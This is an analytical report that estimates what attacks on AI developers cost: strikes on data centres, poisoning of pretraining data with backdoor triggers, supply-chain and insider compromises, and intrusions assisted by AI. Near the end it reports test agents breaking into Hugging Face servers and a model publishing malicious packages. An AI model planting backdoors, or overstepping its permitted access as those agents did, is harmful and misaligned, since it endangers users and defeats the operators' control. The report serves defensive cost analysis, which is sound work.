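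A small group has no territory to bomb in retaliation, but its members would risk prison if the police identified them. Thanh Niên relays a warning from CSIS analysts that terrorists inside the United States could attack data centres there, since civilian drones are easy to buy. Such a group could probably afford the Gladstone price. Harris and Harris accept that no site can be impenetrable and recommend making attacks traceable, so that the threat of punishment is credible. Traceability raises *q*, the chance of being caught, in the condition for a profitable attack.

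### Service, data and training time

An attack on a data centre can interrupt a service, destroy data or delay a model's training. These losses have different remedies, which a single damage figure does not show.

Service is the easiest thing to restore if the operator has prepared. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. According to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, so the attack interrupted service for only about one client in 20.

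Data lost in an attack on a data centre may be unrecoverable. After the first damage in Bahrain, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did before the second zone failed in April. By September, the company had exhausted every option for recovering the remaining data. Data can also be lost permanently in peacetime. DW reports that a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg took 3.6 million websites offline, and that some data was lost for good because the backups were in the same building.

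Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training so that they can resume after a fault. If a recent copy exists at another site, an attack on a data centre destroys only the training done since that copy was saved. If every copy was in the damaged building, the developer may have to start again. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* warns that even a slight disruption can have long-term consequences for training. That seems too strong for a short outage at a developer with recent copies elsewhere, but is plausible for an outage that lasts months.

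The larger loss is probably the wait for another cluster. With so few chips available to rent in late 2026, a developer that lost 100,000 might be unable to replace them quickly at any price. A developer with several sites could move its most important run and postpone something else, so it would in effect lose the least valuable work on its schedule. A developer with one large site would have nowhere to move the run.

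The Yandex strikes are the closest thing to a test of what disabling AI data centres would cost. Ukraine hit the sites that house the company's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Thanh Niên reports that the strikes disrupted Yandex's AI training, but the length of the delay is unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia may already be three to five years behind. A six-month delay could matter far more to a company competing for the lead.

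### What protection buys

Spreading work across sites helps only if the sites are far enough apart. Amazon's zones are meant to back one another up, but in Bahrain the damage affected more than one, and the company said it exceeded what its services could withstand. MiroHost's reserve was in other countries, and it worked. Some operators can't keep a reserve abroad because their governments require data to stay within national borders. Mint gives Russia's strict rules as an example.

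Backing up data is also much cheaper than backing up computing capacity. A developer can store a second copy of a model on a small fraction of the equipment needed to train it, but a complete duplicate of a $2 billion training site costs another $2 billion. Dividing the chips between two sites would roughly halve the loss from one attack but make a single large run harder. The industry is instead moving towards concentration, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* raises the prospect of an economy that depends on a few dozen enormous campuses.

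Hardening a building can still stop the cheapest attacks. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators can put protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and use nets to obstruct aerial surveillance. If these measures cost $10 million, an illustrative figure, they would add only 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion site. Radar and cameras can detect an approaching drone, but aviation law generally forbids the operator to jam it or shoot it down without official permission.

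These measures would not stop an air strike. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by an F-16. The advice in the Gladstone study still holds because it concerned the cheapest attacks. Screens can protect a site from an attacker with $30,000, but they would do little against a government's missiles. Stronger protection requires rebuilding. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities for its planned AI campus, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. The report gives no price for the changes.

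Owners can also try to insure against the loss, but an executive at the insurance broker Marsh says in iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* that insurers are reluctant to take on some of these risks. CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if ordinary policies don't cover acts of war. That would help owners pay for new equipment, but they would still have to wait for it to arrive.

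## Corrupting training data

An attacker may be able to change what a model learns without access to the developer's machines. Frontier models train on enormous collections of text, most of which strangers published on the web. Data poisoning means placing material in such a collection so that the resulting model misbehaves. A web page costs very little to publish, and the total cost of an attack depends mainly on how many poisoned documents it needs and what share of them reaches the model.

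### How outside text reaches a model

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Many start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of saved pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies every document in the public training datasets DCLM and FineWeb, and 97 per cent of the documents available for another, Dolma 3. Software extracts the text from each page, and filters then discard pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. The model trains on the remaining text during pretraining, the stage that gives it most of its knowledge.

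In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Strangers have less influence over this stage, but *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers take some of the examples from public instruction sets, crowd workers and users. Bribed staff and participants in pooled training could also insert text.

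Attackers can want different things from the model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that include malicious code and biased answers to particular questions. Some attackers may just want a worse model. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

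### The cost formula

The cost of planting the documents is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{n \cdot c}{s}$$

Here *n* is the number of poisoned documents the attack needs in the training data, *c* is the cost of planting one, and *s* is the share that survives collection and filtering. The attacker has to plant *n*/*s* documents for *n* to reach training.

If *n* is 250, *c* is $1 and *s* is 0.1, the attacker plants 2,500 documents for $2,500. The 250 comes from an experiment, but the $1 and the 0.1 are assumptions. An attacker who planted 2,500 would fall short about half the time, because 250 is only the average number that survive. If each document survives independently, planting about 2,830 would cost 13 per cent more and give a 98 per cent chance of reaching 250. The larger risk is that they don't survive independently, because one new filtering rule could remove every document that came from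 the same website or had the same style.

The formula excludes the work of designing the attack and any penalty for getting caught. The chance of arrest for posting text under a false name is probably tiny, so the penalty hardly matters. An attack that costs $2,500 in total and has a 1 per cent chance of success would be profitable on average if success were worth more than $250,000.

### Expired domains

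*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of the cost of poisoning a real dataset. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, consists of links to about 400 million images, with captions, so each developer has to download the images from their original addresses. Some of the domains hosting them had expired, and anybody could buy one and put different images there.

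The expired domains held 0.71 per cent of the images. The team calculated that, at market prices for domain names, about $60 would have bought enough of them to control 0.01 per cent of the dataset. That is some 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each, which was often enough for existing attacks. The price per image rises as the attacker buys more, because the attacker starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar, but $1,000 would still have bought at least 0.05 per cent of the dataset.

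The researchers recommended a cheap defence in which a dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the image, alongside each link, and the person downloading the image discards it if the fingerprint has changed. The download tool img2dataset can now run this check automatically. The check also rejects images that their owners have only resized, so the developer loses some good data. Datasets that supply stored files instead of links avoid the problem. The $60 price was therefore for exploiting a weakness in lists of links, and is a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a language model that trains on archived text.

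### How many documents an attack needs

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As is usual, they trained larger models on more text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also tried half and double the usual amount of text for the two smaller sizes, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

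The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each successive token is, and regarded a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

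The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two further tests. One used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The other used fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, to make an existing 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

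This is good evidence that a larger dataset doesn't automatically dilute the poison. But few attackers would gain much from making a model produce gibberish, and the models tested were far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

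### A constant number or a fixed share

The cost of poisoning a frontier model depends heavily on whether this result holds for much larger datasets. The illustrative table again uses *c* = $1 and *s* = 0.1, with 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in the experiment. The last row assumes a frontier model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Training data | 250 documents always suffice | 0.0035 per cent needed | 0.1 per cent needed |
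|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 billion tokens | $2,500 | $2,500 | $71,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | $2,500 | $54,000 | $1.5 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | $2,500 | $3.1 million | $89 million |

Nearly anyone could afford to spend $2,500. The $89 million attack would cost enough to cover the reported cost of training GPT-4, and the attacker would also have to plant 89 million documents undetected. The experiment supports the first column up to 260 billion tokens, and the last row extrapolates to nearly 60 times that number.

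The right column also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a generally worse model, with no trigger, probably does need a certain share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

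where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. They proved that under fairly ordinary mathematical conditions *a* should equal 2, so that halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry a lot of useful information. They built a simplified model that they could solve exactly, in which a number *q* sets how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of features to learn grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is plentiful. If *q* is 4, for example, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second.

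This theory can't confirm or refute the 250-document result, because it concerns overall quality and the experiments involved no backdoor. It suggests that corrupting 250 documents in a 15-trillion-token dataset would have practically no effect on overall quality. Under the theory, the exponent can also change with scale, so it is risky to extrapolate from small experiments on general damage.

### Harmful actions, larger models and later training

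Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker because it made an AI agent issue a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's computer. The team trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, and then post-trained each model on clean data.

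The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability on a single attempt. The command almost never appeared without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

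This behaviour needed far more poisoned documents than gibberish did. The 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 short documents, which would cost $5 million to plant if *c* is $1 and *s* is 0.1. The team also tried 2,500 documents ($25,000 on the same assumptions) with the rare-string trigger, and success fell to 1.4 per cent in a single run. Success was only 0.8 per cent in a run with twenty times as many documents, so neither figure is precise. An attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of agents might be satisfied with 1 per cent, but no experiment has shown that 250 documents can produce a harmful action. The file-path trigger might need fewer documents than the rare string, but the team didn't try it at lower doses.

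The attack succeeded more often in larger models. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so this shows that larger models are more susceptible to a given amount of poisoned data. It doesn't show what happens when the dataset grows too, as it would at a frontier developer.

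Graf and colleagues found that clean post-training removed more of the effect of poisoning from their largest model than from their smallest. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After clean post-training, it fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. The largest model kept less than 15 per cent of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40 per cent.

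The studies may disagree because post-training covers ordinary questions that would reveal a preference for Boeing but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to train the backdoor away. Both studies also used small models. Post-training will probably remove some mild biases, but developers shouldn't count on it to remove a backdoor.

An attacker may also be able to reduce *n* by choosing the poisoned examples carefully. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with a handful of poisoned examples. The attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which examples they used, with the number held fixed. They trained a second model to predict which sets would work best, and roughly estimated that such a search would cost $75 to $150 in computing.

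That estimate looks somewhat low for their main results, which took 1,500 trial runs of about three minutes each, or 75 hours on one chip. At $3 an hour, the rent for an H100 in August 2026, those runs would cost $225, and the team used the newer H200. The difference hardly matters to an attacker. If each surviving document costs $10, as it does when *c* is $1 and *s* is 0.1, a $225 search pays for itself once it saves the attacker 23 documents.

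The saving is unproven for pretraining, where each trial would mean pretraining another model. Even in fine-tuning, the chosen examples were somewhat fragile. When the team doubled the clean data and left the poison unchanged, the attack failed completely under one training method, though its success rate reached 71 per cent in the best run under another. Sets chosen for one model beat random sets on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, but on only four for the third. An attacker who doesn't know the target model would therefore gain less from the search.

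### What share survives

Assuming that one document in ten survives overestimates the attacker's success, at least for text posted in public comments. Graf and colleagues inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of web pages and ran them through the extraction and filtering software for Dolma 3. They found that 3.4 per cent of pages carried comments, that text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and that 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an *s* of 0.13 per cent.

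On that figure, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. But most of those pages don't accept comments, and skipping them costs almost nothing. Among pages that do, *s* is about 4 per cent, so the attacker would need around 6,300 comments. They would cost $6,300 at $1 each, or $63 if automated posting cut the price to an illustrative 1 cent.

Those sums combine two experiments that used texts of very different lengths. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, 8,400 comments would have to survive, and the attacker would need to post about 210,000. That would cost $210,000 at $1 each, or $2,100 at 1 cent each. No published experiment has settled which measure is right.

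Most of the poisoned pages probably failed the filters for reasons unrelated to the attack, since pages with ordinary comments passed only 7.2 per cent of the time. The true survival rate could be lower than 4 per cent, because the team posted nothing on live websites and a saved page may not show a site's spam protection. A frontier developer's private filters may also be stricter than Dolma 3's.

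How much poisoned text survives into training varies greatly with the attack method and the content. Text in automated web advertisements never reached the dataset, because the crawler's saved text doesn't include it. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The backdoor that needs only 250 documents relies on gibberish, so it may be among the easiest to remove.

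### Medical misinformation and propaganda

False claims in training data can do harm without a trigger, and language models can write them very cheaply. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for $5 and used them to replace 0.001 per cent of a 100-billion-token training set. The resulting model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content but did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. They estimated that the same attack on Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

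The measured $5 covers only the cost of writing the articles. The researchers put them straight into the dataset, so they paid nothing for publication and lost no articles to filters. With *c* at $1 and *s* at 0.1, planting the 2,000 articles would cost $20,000, and planting the 40,000 would cost $400,000. The larger estimate assumes that the attack needs a fixed share of the data, which the researchers didn't test on a model of that size.

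The Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, may be the closest thing to a real attempt on this scale. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. A March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found a much smaller effect. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 per cent, mainly on subjects that reputable sources had barely covered.

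Neither result measures data poisoning. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim can come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved instead of from its training. The network's costs aren't public, so its 3.6 million articles don't give a value for *c*. There is even less evidence of backdoors in use. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed published evidence up to August 2026 and found no documented case in which somebody had planted a dormant instruction in AI agents and later used it to cause widespread destruction.

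### What filtering and provenance checks cost

Some defences are nearly free. A developer can remove comments from web pages before training, which reduces *s* to zero for that route and loses little text, since only 3.4 per cent of pages in the sample had comments. Website owners can require people to log in before they post. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added user text with suspicion. They give no prices, but the main drawbacks would probably be the cost of storage and a delay before the model could learn from recent comments.

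Stricter provenance checks, which admit text only from known and trusted sources, are much more expensive. Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in the public datasets, so a developer who refused anonymous web text would have to find most of its data elsewhere. The developer could instead give trusted sources more weight, but any poisoned documents would remain in the training data.

Content filters raise the attacker's costs. In the $2,500 example, a filter that caught 90 per cent of the poisoned documents would push the cost to $25,000, and one that caught 99 per cent would push it to $250,000. Filtering is difficult because poisoned documents are so rare. A dataset of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, and an attacker needs to poison only 250 of them. A filter that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of clean documents would discard about 1.5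 million of them to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues report that their most effective poison was ordinary prose, with no unusual format for a filter to recognise.

A developer could have a language model screen all of its training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a market price of $0.75 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. At that rate, reading 15 trillion tokens would cost about $11 million. A developer with its own chips would pay less, and a small specialised classifier would be cheaper still, though probably less accurate. The $11 million is many times what the attacker spends, but a single reading would check for poisoned text from every attacker.

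Developers can also limit the damage after training. Hu and colleagues regard this as the more practical defence for agents, because the agent still has to run a command whatever the trigger is. Software can block risky commands or ask a person to approve them. Such controls wouldn't help with false medical advice, but Alber and colleagues checked their models' answers against a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content.

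If all of this fails, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. For a model that cost $78 million to train, like GPT-4, an $11 million filter pays for itself if it reduces the chance of retraining by about 14 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if the model is more expensive or the filter also improves data quality.

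## Compromising software, staff and model delivery

Poisoned text has to survive the developer's filters and then training. An attacker who can change the developer's software or replace the finished model file avoids both obstacles. Breaking in usually takes more skill than posting on the web, but many companies use the same software, so one break-in can affect thousands of them.

### From training code to the user

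An AI developer's training code relies on open-source packages, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use. Developers download most Python packages from one website, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Packages often need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so an AI company runs code written by people its engineers don't know. A build system then tests and assembles the software. It runs mostly unattended and often holds the credentials needed to publish the software.

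Training produces the model's weights, which the developer stores as files and copies to the data centres that run the model. Developers who give their models away usually publish the weights on a hub such as Hugging Face. Serving software loads the weights and answers requests. Some users send their requests through a gateway, which forwards them to models from several companies.

A malicious package on a training cluster can expose code, data and credentials. An attacker who can overwrite stored weights can substitute an altered model, and if the weights are on a model hub, everyone who downloaded them would get the altered copy. An attacker who controls a gateway can read and change the model's answers without altering the model.

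The risk of compromise also grows with the number of software packages a developer uses. For illustration, if a developer uses 1,000 packages and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is 9.5 per cent. A compromised package can affect every developer that uses it.

A developer can record a cryptographic hash of the weights and check it before loading them. This costs almost nothing and detects later changes, but it doesn't help if the attacker altered the model before the developer recorded the hash. The equivalent check for packages fails if the attacker has the publisher's credentials.

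### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway package. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists Stripe and Netflix among LiteLLM's users, and several frameworks for building AI agents install it automatically. A gateway is an unusually good place to steal keys because it needs one for every AI provider it connects to.

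Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports that LiteLLM normally gets about 97 million downloads a month and that the attackers are believed to have stolen around 500,000 credentials. It gives no figure for financial losses.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that the first appeared at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined the package at about 13:38, almost three hours later. CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. At three million downloads a day, there would be about 375,000 downloads in three hours, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, safe versions. If the shorter period is right, the attackers would have needed at least six credentials per download to reach the total of 500,000. So either the longer period is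 right, or the total is too high or includes other thefts.

No source gives the attackers' costs, but the timeline gives some idea of their effort. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to the compromise five days earlier of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM and other projects run in their build systems. Red Sky Alliance traces the first intrusion at Trivy to late February. The attackers registered the domain that received the stolen data the day before the LiteLLM attack, and they compromised another package, Telnyx, three days after it.

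If three people worked on the campaign for a month at $15,000 each, their wages would total $45,000, or 9 cents for each of the 500,000 credentials. The wages are invented, but the cost per credential would still be under a dollar if they were ten times higher.

The attackers depended on LiteLLM's existing users. An attacker can create a new package for free, but hardly anyone will install it. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published new malicious packages on PyPI during a 2026 test that went wrong, they reached only about fifteen real systems within an hour, according to *Failure got cheap* by the security blogger lucavauda.

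### What brokers pay for unknown flaws

Instead of stealing credentials, an attacker can use a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Brokers buy working exploits for such flaws and resell them. One of them, Crowdfense, published these prices in 2024, as reported in SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*:

| Target | Price offered |
|---|---:|
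| iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | up to $5 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | $3–5 million |
| Safari browser | up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | up to $3 million |

In August 2026, lucavauda was still quoting the same figures. Prices had risen considerably before then. In 2019, Crowdfense offered $3 million for an exploit that could take over an iPhone or Android phone without any action by its owner, according to Security Affairs.

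These market prices are what the broker offers to pay researchers, and the broker's customers presumably pay more. The highest prices are for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take control of the device, and for exclusive use of a vulnerability nobody has reported. Crowdfense pays proportionally less for part of a chain, which may explain why RAND's example price for running code through Chrome was only $500,000.

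An exploit's listed price doesn't cover choosing a victim, delivering the exploit, using the access it gives or replacing it when someone discovers the flaw. If each use carries a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a $3 million exploit lasts ten uses on average and costs $300,000 per use. A less careful attacker with a one-in-two chance of discovery would pay $1.5 million per use.

None of the products in the table stores a frontier model. An exploit for an employee's phone might reveal messages and login codes, but the attacker would still have to get from the phone to the weights. Crowdfense also buys flaws in enterprise software, which is closer to what a developer's servers run. The published accounts of the LiteLLM attack don't mention any purchased exploit, and an attacker who can steal a publisher's credentials has little reason to spend $3 million on one.

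### What insiders cost

An insider can provide access without any exploit. The bribe has to exceed what the insider expects to lose, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. An engineer who owns $5 million of company shares and has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and losing them would want at least $1 million, before counting the risk of prison. A contractor who would lose $30,000 in future wages might accept a little over $6,000 for the same risk. These figures are illustrative, but real cases show a similar spread.

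In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer records. The breach affected 69,461 people. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information. It estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit against the contractor TaskUs alleged that one support agent received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. At that rate, one photograph for every affected customer would have cost the criminals about $13.9 million, so they probably paid much less for most of the records.

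In another bribery case in 2025, Brazilian police arrested an employee of C&M Software, which connects banks to the country's instant payment system. He said he had sold his login and further help for an even smaller sum, 15,000 reais (about $2,800). The thieves took more than 500 million reais (roughly $100 million) from one client alone. Like LiteLLM, C&M connected many customers to many services, and a junior employee could sell access worth far more than his salary.

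Large bribes don't always work. In 2020, a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malicious software. The employee told the company, and the FBI arrested the man. Criminals can also avoid paying in advance. In 2025, people claiming to represent the Medusa ransomware group offered a BBC reporter 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his laptop, then raised the offer to 25 per cent.

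Each time an attacker tries to recruit an employee, the employee may report it. If one employee in twenty would accept and one in four would tell the company, the attacker is five times as likely to reach an informer first as an accomplice. A developer can further reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve any change to stored weights. If one person in twenty is corruptible, both people are corruptible in only about one pair in 400. This rule takes some staff time, and probably does more than a pay rise to keep an insider from altering a model.

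The published sums are for access to customer data and payment systems. No documented case shows how much an attacker would have to pay someone who can change a frontier model. Such a person would probably be more like the engineer than the contractor.

### The price of patience

An attacker can also become an insider by volunteering. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid maintainer did most of the work on it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements in late 2021 and gradually gained authority to publish new versions. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given the attacker access to many Linux servers.

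Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. It had been in public releases for five weeks but had mostly reached test versions of Linux. The contributor's identity is still unknown.

The cost is also unknown. If the work took half of one engineer's time for two and a half years, at a full-time rate of $150,000 a year, it cost about $190,000. Ten such identities would cost about $1.9 million, less than the top price on Crowdfense's list for one Chrome exploit. An attacker who can wait that long may therefore get broader access for less money, but could lose the whole investment if someone investigates a slow login.

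### How AI changes the cost of labour

Most of these costs are wages, and language models can now do part of the work. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* uses a simple economic model that subtracts the one-off cost of an exploit from the total profit across its victims. In this model, a lower cost makes smaller groups of victims worth attacking. If a flaw costs $20,000 to find and exploit and each victim brings in $20, the attacker needs 1,000 victims to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, 100 victims are enough. A frontier developer may well depend on software with few users, which criminals have traditionally ignored and its makers have had little reason to protect.

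The researchers tested the idea by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Running the model cost $270. It reported 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe, so the model cost $90 per severe flaw, excluding the researchers' time. If they had spent half an hour checking each report at an illustrative $100 an hour, that would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as running the model.

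Models can also increase the profit from each victim by finding valuable material in stolen files. In the same study, using models to search half a million emails cost $60 to $100 and found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, which cost $1.50. An intruder at an AI company could search for more credentials the same way.

The study's economic model omits the chance of failure and the risk of punishment, and it assumes an attacker who wants money. Its authors also thought in May 2025 that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. Less than a year later, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed that this was no longer true. Carlini and colleagues reported the following measured costs for using the model:

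| Work done by the model | Cost |
|---|---:|
| 1,000 searches for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system | under $20,000 |
| Several hundred searches in FFmpeg, a video library | about $10,000 |
| Working Linux exploit built from a known flaw, in half a day | under $1,000 |
| More difficult Linux exploit, in under a day | under $2,000 |

The OpenBSD searches produced one critical flaw and several dozen other findings. If several dozen means about 40, each finding cost up to $500 on average. Engineers with no security training also got working exploits by asking the model to look for flaws overnight.

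The same tests give some reasons for caution. The critical OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had no working remote exploit. It found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers on the same machine, but couldn't exploit that flaw either. An AI developer that rents its servers relies heavily on that separation.

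### The cost of a whole intrusion

Finding a flaw is only one stage of an intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

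AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt but published no price. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used them all would cost $500. Each success would then cost about $1,700 at a success rate of three in ten, $830 at six in ten and $5,000 at one in ten. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000. On these assumptions, any saving is modest. The larger change is probably that an attacker who can't hire a hundred experts can immediately start a hundred copies of a model.

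Long attacks also magnify small improvements in skill. If every step is equally hard and independent of the others, the chance of completing all 32 is

$$P = s^{32}$$

where *s* is the chance of completing one step. A model that completes 93 per cent of steps finishes one attack in ten, while one that completes 98.4 per cent finishes six in ten. The formula also favours the defender. Adding one step that stops nine attackers in ten would cut the better model's success rate from 60 to 6 per cent.

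AISI's network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. This matters because an attacker can keep making cheap attempts only until somebody notices. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of detection that ends the campaign, the attacker eventually succeeds 25 per cent of the time, even if attempts are free. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the attacker succeeds 91 per cent of the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as finding that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

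AISI also tested a separate copy of its own research platform that held no real data. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a model that started with an ordinary researcher's access found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The whole project cost less than £1,000. A basic alert system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the activity.

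This is the closest published test to an intrusion at an AI laboratory, though the £150 covers only the stages after the attacker has gained access. It also excludes the time of staff from three teams, who worked on the project over two weeks. If that time was equivalent to four people working full-time for the two weeks at £1,500 a week each, labour would have cost £12,000, at least twelve times the token bill.

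### The Hugging Face breach

The largest documented case of AI agents attacking a real company was an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator control over several groups of its servers. lucavauda reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, and that most of these actions achieved nothing. No human directed the individual steps, and OpenAI had switched off its usual misuse safeguards for the test.

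The agents appear to have explored the systems without damaging them. An attacker with the same control over a model hub might have tried to alter files that many other companies download, but the published account contains no evidence that the agents did this.

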